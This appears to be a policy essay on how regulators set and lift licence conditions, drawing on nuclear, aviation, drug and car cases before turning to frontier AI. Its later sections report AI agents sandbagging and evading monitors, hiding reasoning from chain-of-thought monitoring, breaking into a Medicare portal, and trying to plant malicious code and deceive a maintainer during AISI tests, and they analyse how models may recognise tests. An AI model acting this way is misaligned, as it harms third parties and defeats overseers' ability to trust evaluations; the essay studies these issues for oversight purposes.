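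The Brumadinho case suggests that access to the site is not enough. On the prosecutors' account, the auditors knew in May 2018 that the dam was unstable, while the officials who inspected it in November apparently did not. The auditors had no incentive to tell the officials, who would have had to discover the problem during a visit. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to send their draft findings and calculations to it and the licensee at the same time. However, auditors in Gujarat already reported to both, and this did not help while they were inventing their reports.

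### Re-checking

Repeat tests were a large part of why the Gujarat reform worked, because they let the regulator check an auditor's report against a separate test. There is tentative evidence that they worked even without bonuses. Some audit firms still had clients under the old rules, and a firm's reports on those clients became more accurate when the colleges tested one of them.

Even for rare disasters, a regulator can re-check the measurable parts of a review. It can't measure a dam's chance of collapsing, but it can repeat the readings of water pressure inside the dam, retest the strength of the material and have another engineer redo the calculation from the raw data.

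A regulator could also test the reviewers themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. For safety cases, the regulator could add serious errors to some of the documents it gives reviewers and count how many they find. It would then know, without waiting for a disaster, what share of these errors reviewers catch, and could identify reviewers who are careless or too eager to please. The results would apply only to the kinds of error that the regulator had thought to add.

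## When are conditions lifted?

Sooner or later a licensee asks to be free of a condition, and the regulator has to decide whether the evidence from inspectors and reviewers is good enough. A condition can end in four ways:

- The licensee meets a stated test, such as a set of inspections before a restart.
- New evidence makes the condition unnecessary.
- The condition expires on a date fixed in advance.
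- The regulator yields to cost or political pressure while the hazard stays the same.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these has happened, because a regulator that yields usually gives a technical reason. Malaysia postponed its ban on Lynas's radioactive imports and then dropped it, citing early laboratory results. If a regulator would have let the activity continue even with unfavourable evidence, the evidence was not the reason for its decision.

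### Davis-Besse: the inspection that could wait

The NRC made two such decisions about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in just over two years, with very different results.

The first concerned a deadline. Inspectors had found cracks at another plant in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. In August 2001, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting them meant shutting down, and Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but then agreed with the company on a compromise date of 16 February.

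Soon after the shutdown, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten through the lid's six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

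The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve (2003) rejected this conclusion on the Commission's behalf in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He replied that the expert staff had unanimously seen no significant safety concern in waiting until February, and that the nozzle cracks turned out to be of the size and type they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC knew about the corrosion when the agency agreed to the February date.

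Meserve was right that the staff could not have weighed a danger they did not know about, but their decision was weak even on the known danger. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether a plant should shut down and had borrowed guidance meant for licence amendments. The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, yet still exceeded the level it generally accepts. The agency also gave no written rationale for more than a year. The staff may have sincerely believed that the reactor was safe, but without a rule for judging the evidence, they could not show that it had settled the question.

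### Davis-Besse: the restart

The NRC handled the restart much more strictly. Within a week of the discovery, it sent FirstEnergy a letter recording six commitments, including one to get the NRC's approval before restarting. A panel of NRC managers, specialists and resident inspectors then took over supervision of the plant, and in August 2002 it issued a checklist of everything the company had to resolve before the restart.

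The final version, set out in NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), had 31 items. Some were physical, such as replacing the lid and testing the containment building for leaks. Others covered how the company worked, including how it handled known faults and whether it gave the regulator complete information. A new lid alone would not have been enough, because FirstEnergy's own analysis had blamed a management focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum the rules required.

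Inspectors closed the items one at a time, and the NRC published most of their reports before the restart. Some items had no clear pass mark. For example, inspectors still found deficiencies in the system for recording and correcting faults, but they closed that item because they considered the fixes so far good enough for a restart and the company had promised more fixes. The overall standard was "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely, which leaves a lot to judgement.

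The NRC's delay of the restart is the best sign that evidence decided the matter. On 23 November 2003 FirstEnergy declared the plant ready, apart from a few remaining jobs, and asked for approval. In December equipment failed and NRC inspectors found problems that the company's assessments had missed, so the NRC postponed its meeting to discuss the restart. Grobe (2004), in *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, reports that the panel he chaired also asked NRC staff for any remaining concerns and added them to the list of issues to resolve. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004, almost 25 months after the shutdown.

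FirstEnergy had been wrong about its own readiness, so the NRC attached new conditions to the approval. For five years the company had to hire outside organisations to assess its operations, engineering, correction of faults and safety culture every year. FirstEnergy chose and paid the assessors, a conflict of interest that the NRC partly offset by requiring the company to name them 90 days in advance and to submit all their results within 45 days of completion. According to the NRC's *Completion of Requirements of 2004 Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2009), its inspectors also checked the assessors' independence, watched some of them at work and, for the first three years, assessed the safety culture themselves.

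The special supervision ended in stages. In May 2005, after more than a year of safe operation, NRC announced that it was dissolving the panel and replacing it with normal oversight plus extra inspections (NRC, 2005). The outside assessments continued until 2008 and numbered 20, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. In September 2009, NRC confirmed that the order required no further assessments.

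That duty expired once the company had completed five rounds. The NRC concluded that the plant's performance had improved, but the order had no clause extending the rounds if the results were bad, so the NRC would have had to issue a new order.

Less than six months later, the plant had cracked nozzles again. Henry (2010) reported in the Toledo Blade that FirstEnergy had found flaws in 24 of the 69 nozzles on the replacement lid during a refuelling stop. The NRC said that the company had caught the cracks and leakage well before they threatened the structure. The lid was unused when it came from an unfinished plant in Michigan. World Nuclear News' *Reactor head replacement brought forward* reported that FirstEnergy would fit another lid in autumn 2011, with nozzles made of an alloy less likely to crack.

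The NRC had confirmed in 2002 that the Michigan lid met the engineering code. But the code allowed the crack-prone alloy, so FirstEnergy could pass the restart test with part of the original cause still in place. The outside assessors were examining how people worked rather than the lid's metal. The more useful safeguard in 2010 was FirstEnergy's promise, made before the restart, to check the lid for leaks at every refuelling stop.

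### Boeing's production limit

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, grounded 171 aircraft of that type. FAA (2024) announced on 24 January that it had approved an inspection and maintenance process that each aircraft had to complete before flying again. The FAA also told Boeing that it would not allow any increase in MAX production.

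A mechanic could check whether the condition for lifting the grounding had been met, but the production limit had no such test. Mike Whitaker, the head of the FAA, said Boeing could not expand production until the agency was satisfied that the company had dealt with its quality problems (Fortune, 2024). He gave no measure of quality and no date.

A six-week audit found multiple cases in which Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems had allegedly broken manufacturing quality rules, according to *FAA Halts Production Expansion of Boeing 737 MAX* (Clarke, 2024). In February Whitaker told Boeing to write an action plan, which the FAA reviewed in May, four months after the limit took effect. The plan tracked six indicators, including the share of workers judged proficient, parts shortages, hours of rework per aircraft and jobs left unfinished when an aircraft left the factory. Boeing therefore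 helped to write the criteria for lifting the limit, and it had reason to choose indicators that it expected to improve.

The limit then rose in steps:

| Date | Monthly output of the 737 MAX | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | No increase allowed; limit of 38 | Door-plug accident |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA inspections of the production lines |
| May 2026 | 47 | Boeing's own test of its system at 47, then a final FAA review |
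| Late 2027 (planned) | 52 | Stable output at 47 |

The figures before October 2025 are a misleading guide to how much the limit restrained Boeing, because actual production in 2024 was well below the ceiling (Fortune, 2025). A factory that builds fewer aircraft than it is allowed to provides no evidence of how it would perform at the limit, so for part of those 21 months the FAA learned little about faster production.

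The May 2026 increase had a firmer basis, since Boeing had already tried the new rate. An FAA spokesperson told AviationPros that inspectors had reviewed the production lines extensively and that the agency supported the increase. In Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026), chief executive Kelly Ortberg called all the indicators "very positive", but without the figures, outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

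Boeing had strong financial reasons to raise output, which The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* called crucial to paying down the company's debt. Still, 28 months passed between the original limit and the step to 47, so the regulator doesn't seem to have given way quickly. Ortberg expected to reach that rate within a couple of months. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reported that by October 2026 Boeing was taking longer than expected to show that it could hold the rate, and had planned the step to 52 for late 2027. A month later the company cleared a regulatory hurdle for an additional production line, but it must still complete an FAA audit before the line can deliver aircraft (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

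### Drugs on sale before the final trial

FirstEnergy and Boeing had to produce their evidence before they could do more, but American drug companies can sometimes sell a drug first and produce the evidence afterwards. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease, based on an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, this sign is often tumour shrinkage. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA lifts the condition by converting the approval to a regular one. If it does not, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

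The FDA accepts this risk because some patients would die while waiting for the full evidence. A scheme like this should therefore produce some failures. If every drug later passed its trial, the FDA would almost certainly have been turning away others that worked.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024), a study in the medical journal JAMA, examined what happened to 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. All had more than five years of follow-up.

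| Outcome | Number of uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 | 15% |

The scheme is supposed to produce withdrawals like these ten. The conversions are harder to defend. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 uses, so at least nine of the 29 conversions went ahead without such a result.

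The FDA often accepted evidence of how long patients went before their cancer got worse instead. In a larger group of 48 conversions, it relied on this measure in 21 cases and on survival in 19. Delaying the disease may well be worth something to a patient, and the delay takes less time to measure than survival. But it doesn't always lead to a longer life, and most patients would take "benefit" to mean a longer or better life. The FDA could say that these drugs had met the test only because the test allowed a substitute for that result.

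### Who gains from delay

The cases differ most in what happens while the evidence is missing.

| Case | Who judged the evidence | Time taken | While the evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse restart | NRC panel and inspectors | 25 months | The reactor stood idle |
| Boeing 737 MAX output | FAA inspectors | 21 months to the first increase | Boeing could not exceed the limit |
| Accelerated approval of cancer drugs | FDA | Over 6 years for some | The drug stayed on sale |

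Every month without evidence cost FirstEnergy money, so it had good reason to answer the NRC's questions quickly. A drug company that owes its regulator evidence may prefer to wait. Suppose a drug earns *V* a year and stays on sale until the results of its confirmatory trial are in, and the trial has a probability *p* of failing, which would end sales. Postponing the trial by a year then gives the company an extra year of sales if the drug fails, so the expected gain is *pV*.

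Suppose instead that the approval lapses on the day the trial is due unless the trial has succeeded by then. Postponing the trial by a year would then cost the company a year of sales if the drug would have passed, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*V*. With *V* at 100 and *p* at 40%, changing the default turns an expected gain of 40 into an expected loss of 60.

Under the open-ended arrangement, the companies with the worst drugs gain most from delaying the trial. At a failure rate of 80%, delay is worth 80 a year. This calculation leaves out the cost of the trial and any extra sales from a successful result. Most researchers presumably want to know whether their drug works, but a regulator should not have to depend on that motive.

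The NRC dealt with the Davis-Besse reactor both when it was running and when it was shut down, which allows a rough comparison. In 2001 the reactor was running, and the NRC needed grounds to stop it. The Inspector General thought the agency had come to demand absolute proof of danger before it would act, though the Commission denied this. In December 2003 the reactor was idle, and the NRC could delay the restart without proving that the plant was dangerous. The change in default from running to shut down does not fully explain the difference in the NRC's approach, because by then the agency was also under investigation by Congress's auditors and had to answer for a near-disaster.

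A strict default can also cause harm. If a good drug's approval lapses because its trial recruited patients slowly, the people it was helping lose it. The regulator can reduce this problem by allowing enough time for a properly run trial and by letting existing patients continue while it stops new prescriptions. It could also grant one extension and publish its reasons. It should be wary of extending a permission automatically until it reaches a decision, since that rule let the Indian Point nuclear plant run for years after its licences' expiry dates.

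Another remedy is to make the licensee start collecting evidence before it gets permission. In 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and simplified the procedure for withdrawing a drug.

### Writing the test in advance

A regulator should write the test for lifting a condition when it imposes the condition, before the licensee has spent money in the hope of a particular result. A usable test specifies what will be measured, what counts as a pass and who does the measuring. Whitaker's original statement about Boeing specified none of these. Confirmatory trials usually specify all three, so the conversions without a survival or quality-of-life benefit are more troubling because they can't be blamed on a vague test.

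In 2001 the NRC staff had no suitable test for deciding when a plant should shut down, and they did not promptly record how they reached their decision. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for such decisions, and the NRC disagreed. A written test can leave room for judgement and still require officials to record how they used it. This would address a reasonable objection to very detailed guidance, that the next emergency may look nothing like the last.

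A regulator cannot foresee everything. The Davis-Besse panel revised its checklist three times in response to inspections and other findings, and it would have been foolish to ignore a newly discovered fault because the August 2002 version had missed it. But a regulator that can revise the checklist freely can keep a plant closed indefinitely, or quietly drop an item that the company is failing. A fair compromise would let the regulator add an item only when it can point to a specific fault, and remove one only if it publishes its reasons.

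Who decides whether a condition has been met matters as well as how the condition is worded. If the NRC had accepted FirstEnergy's word in November 2003, the plant would have passed the checklist before it was ready. The company had carried out many thorough evaluations by then, but had still missed problems that the NRC's team found within weeks. Where a test depends on the licensee's own indicators, as Boeing's partly does, the regulator needs to measure some of them itself.

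### Lifting in steps, with a way back

A regulator that lifts a condition in steps can learn from each step before it allows the next. How much it learns depends on how often the problem appears. Suppose a factory leaves a dangerous defect in 1 of every 500 aircraft, and someone notices each defect as soon as it occurs. At 42 aircraft a month, the factory builds 294 in seven months, roughly the gap between Boeing's two increases. The chance that at least one is defective is 1 − (499/500)²⁹⁴, or about 44%. The regulator would more likely than not see a clean record and approve the next step.

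To have a 95% chance of seeing a defect, the FAA would have to wait for almost 1,500 aircraft, or about three years of production. No manufacturer would accept three years between small production increases, and the FAA would be waiting for a defect it wants to prevent. It therefore makes sense for the FAA to track rework and unfinished jobs, which are common enough for changes to show up within weeks. These measures are useful only if they rise before serious defects do, and the FAA should test that assumption against past cases.

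At Davis-Besse, the NRC reduced supervision in steps rather than allowing higher output in steps. Its inspectors watched the restart around the clock, and an extra resident inspector stayed at the plant. The order also required the company to stop the reactor midway through its first fuel cycle, examine the lid and the underside of the vessel, and report the results before starting again. That outage, in January 2005, gave the NRC a chance to object while the reactor was already stopped.

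A regulator can build the same advantage into other licences by agreeing beforehand when a lifted condition will be reimposed. For a factory, it could set the level of rework at which production returns to the previous rate until the company has found the cause. Going back from 47 aircraft a month to 42 would cut Boeing's output by about 11%, which is a small enough penalty for the FAA to use.

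## How can a regulator license a hazard that inspection does not show?

The NRC's inspectors could find the remaining faults at Davis-Besse by examining the plant and watching its staff. Inspection is less useful when a product behaves differently during a test than in normal use, or when only the licensee has a record of what happened. American regulators have faced both problems with cars, and frontier AI developers now present both at once.

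### Volkswagen's diesel cars

No company may sell a car in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, published by the state's air pollution regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this check for years. EPA's *Documents Related to Volkswagen Violations for Model Years 2009-2016* lists affected cars from every model year in that period.

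The cars met the limits in the laboratory because their software recognised the test. It did this from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and cut them back in normal driving, when the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which damage health, at up to 40 times the legal standard. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives the total as about 590,000 cars.

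A small university study exposed the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how they used portable instruments on set routes in California and drove one car almost 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways. They also tested two of the cars in CARB's laboratory. The project award was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

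*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the test results. One Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the standard and another's were 5 to 20 times the standard, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

These figures were evidence of a problem but not of its cause. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after the EPA and CARB had demanded an explanation, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports. Yearly certification had failed to expose the problem, but it gave the EPA a way to respond. The agency refused to certify the 2016 two-litre diesels while Volkswagen could not account for the excess.

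Even then the EPA did not know the full extent of the problem. In November 2015 it accused Volkswagen of fitting a similar device to larger engines from model years 2014 to 2016. The company then told officials that all its American three-litre diesels had carried one since 2009. Volkswagen later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

The EPA could not see how Volkswagen's cars behaved outside its test, and repeating the test every year did not change that. Gujarat's auditors falsified readings to please their clients, but even an honest laboratory would have recorded Volkswagen's cars as clean. The West Virginia engineers found the problem because they measured the cars in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test.

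### Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 2 October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell in front of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over the pedestrian before it stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met officials the day after the accident and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, but did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV found out from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise told the press that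 it had shared its material proactively and swiftly.

The California DMV's suspension of Cruise had no set end date and covered both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver ready to take over, so it could still gather evidence.

The DMV needed the original footage, not a better test, because the car's cameras had recorded the whole accident. It knew to ask for the footage only because another agency had mentioned the car's second movement.

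### What is hidden in frontier AI

A developer has to test a new model on tasks to learn what it can do, because the model's design does not show this. The results depend on the tools and access that testers give the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says that Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. It can do this without a person guiding each step, but only "with the right tools and access". A tester who gave Astra no tools might honestly report that it lacked the ability.

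Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives them internet access in some tests and switches off the developers' misuse filters. The public cannot use the models in this form, but a regulator that tested only the filtered version would learn little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy or what the model could do inside the company. A model that completes a dangerous task in such a test has the ability to do it, but a failure does not show that the ability is absent, because better tools or a better prompt might still bring it out.

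Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that did this, whereas an AI model reads the whole task and may detect on its own that the situation looks artificial. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it found that the model could deliberately underperform in tests (known as sandbagging) without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

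OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading this text can expose misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only actions and outputs. Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary text. OpenAI also notes that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

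One piece of OpenAI's evidence for better behaviour is ambiguous, however. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 80 of them. Astra would receive 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 40%. OpenAI's other tests support the explanation that Astra misbehaved less, but one can't tell which is right from a count of flags when the model has become harder to monitor.

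The change has caused a dispute. In July 2025, about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI, had warned that this kind of monitoring was fragile (TNW, 2026). After Astra's launch, reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately limited what outsiders could see in order to improve the model's abilities. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" and said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability".

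Hazards are harder to see when a company uses a model internally. OpenAI says that a new model must now pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it behaves as intended, before staff can use it, and that it monitors the full record of what its models do inside the company. These precautions are sensible, but a regulator that first examines a model at public release would have to take the company's word that it had taken them.

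### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model working by itself over many steps, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. The agent was not a public product and lacked the usual public safeguards.

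Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that the government gave parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
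| 15 September | The agency that runs Medicare confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the portal did not hold individual records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate figures and internal file names that were not public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later described the hack as minor. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that nobody expects OpenAI to face consequences for it.

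The delay matters more than the harm, because Australia's systems had not noticed the access and the government depended on OpenAI to find and report it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it, in a review that covered billions of past runs, and at least another 29 to report it, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". A government review has since recommended a reporting deadline, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), but a deadline would shorten only the time taken to report. OpenAI would have to watch its agents more closely to find such access sooner. Government staff were also slow, as they did not see the email for a day and a half and took until the fifth day to confirm the flaw.

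A company that finds an incident nobody else has noticed has a financial reason to keep quiet. Suppose that reporting it would cost 10 in penalties and bad publicity, and that hiding it would cost 100 if someone found out. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. In Australia that chance seems to have been low. OpenAI reported the access anyway, but a regulator shouldn't count on every developer doing the same.

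An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed making it less risky for companies to report honestly. Under its plan, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators could not use a company's compulsory report to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently. The committee also wants evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", which would make them more likely to find problems that companies had not reported. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, similarly argues that companies should disclose evidence about risks and that government bodies should check it. The Medicare case shows that a government can check very little when it has only the company's email.

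### The AISI incident

A regulator that runs its own tests avoids some of this dependence. In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on a cyber security challenge, over 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

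AISI catalogued 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

These rates come from a particular test in which AISI had switched off the filters and allowed open internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too, so the mistake does not fully explain the behaviour.

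### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible by setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p*. The solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Once *n* is more than about 30, it is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

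| Clean tests | The failure rate could be as high as | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

A model that passes a thousand tests without a failure could still fail 3,000 times a day if the developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. A behaviour that occurs once in a million runs would occur about a thousand times in every billion, but a tester who ran the model 1,000 times would have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

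The same formula shows what a shorter test at AISI would have missed.

| Models | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate | Chance that ten runs show nothing | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8% | 43% | 36 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 75% | 104 |

The models' rates differ greatly, which the overall figure of 43% does not show. A regulator that ran each model ten times would probably catch Mythos 5 and probably clear Sol. Because the estimate for Sol depends on one run, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%.

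AISI's tests do not show that the five models with no incidents are safe. If AISI divided the 44 runs about equally among them, each model had about nine. A model with no incidents in nine runs could plausibly have an incident rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5.

The runs weren't entirely independent, though all of the above assumes they were. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. Dependence can also make a clean record look stronger than it is. If 1,000 runs come in groups of ten, and the runs within each group always behave alike, they provide only as much information as 100 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to 3%.

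### When a model recognises the test

The rule of three also assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If the model detects that it is being tested in a share *r* of the tests, and always behaves well in those, only *n* × (1 − *r*) of the tests provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit becomes roughly 3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*)).

| Share of 1,000 clean tests that the model recognises | Tests that count | The failure rate in use could be as high as |
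|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

Running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them. Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory procedure every time, so repeating it would not have shown the EPA what the cars emitted on the road. The regulator usually doesn't know *r*, so it may mistake a record from the bottom row of the table for one from the top and overestimate the catch rate on which the case for a conditional licence depends.

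A single dangerous test result is still informative, because it shows that the model can misbehave. It is harder to estimate how often the model would do so in ordinary use, because a model may behave worse when it recognises a test. An agent that believes it is in a fictional exercise has less reason to avoid hurting the people in it. AISI's evidence on what its agents believed is mixed. Its technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. If the agent thought they were fictional, the test may overstate how often it would knowingly attack someone. But the targets were real, and an agent that mistakes real people for part of an exercise is dangerous for that reason alone.

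A regulator could estimate *r* using the approach of the on-road study, in which the West Virginia engineers measured two cars both in the laboratory and on the road and compared the results. The regulator would compare how often a model fails in tests with how often it fails in similar real work. If the model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but only 0.1% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises a test, then it is recognising about 90% of tests. The real tasks have to be similar to the tests, or the gap may only reflect a difference in difficulty. The comparison is possible only once someone is using the model, which is a reason to start with limited use under close supervision.

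Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its 54,000 internal tasks. No flags on that many independent tasks would put the upper limit at about 1 in 18,000, if the model treated the tasks as genuine and the monitor missed nothing. OpenAI's simulation did produce flags, so this limit does not apply to Astra.

### What is easier to inspect in AI than in a plant

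An AI agent can leave a complete written record of its work. When AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, they stopped every run within an hour. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using software to scan the transcripts and experts to read them. OpenAI could go back through billions of old runs to look for a kind of misbehaviour it had missed at the time. At Hunterston, by contrast, EDF could see cracks only in the parts of the core it inspected, and had to estimate the rest.

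Regulators can also use these records to check a model that detects when it is being tested, because it cannot predict during a task whether someone will later pick that task for review. If a regulator draws 3,000 records at random from real use and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate in real use, even if the model detects every formal test. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The possibility of review might still improve the model's behaviour, but it would do so in real use as well.

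A random sample of a few thousand records out of billions would almost certainly have missed an event as rare as the Medicare access. Finding it requires searching every record. One person reading a record a minute would need about 1,900 years to get through a billion, so software must do most of the reading. Astra could sometimes evade such software when OpenAI told it to, so the advantage of a complete record shrinks if models become harder to monitor.

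The developer also owns the records, as Cruise owned the crash footage. If the regulator lets the company choose the sample, important records may be left out, as when a video stops too early. The regulator needs to draw the sample itself from the original records and be able to check that none are missing.

The other advantage is that testers can repeat trials. They can start a thousand identical copies of a model on the same task, then change one detail and run the task again. AISI could, for example, make it plainer to the agent that the people it meets are real and see whether it still tries to deceive them. Nobody can build a thousand identical dams and wait for one to collapse, or replay a collapse with a thicker wall, and the DMV could not rerun the accident in San Francisco.

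The trials are harmless only if the testers contain them. AISI's agents had been acting against real people for up to three days before general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch the test, detected them. AISI had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models became more capable. It now plans to restrict that access and add monitoring that can block an agent's action during a test.

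## Which AI laws and bills contain elements of a conditional licence?

No Australian law required OpenAI to hold a licence, so the government had none to suspend when an OpenAI agent got into the country's Medicare portal. Law in the European Union and the United States also lets frontier AI developers start work without permission, though it imposes duties on them. Some American proposals would require a regulator's approval before certain AI work could begin. Others would let developers start without approval but give officials a way to stop them later.

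### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to "take that license away". He also wanted outside experts to audit whether models met safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues published their more cautious case for licensing two months later.

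In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law. An independent oversight body would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensees would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents, and the body could audit applicants. Neither Altman nor the senators proposed an end date for the licence.

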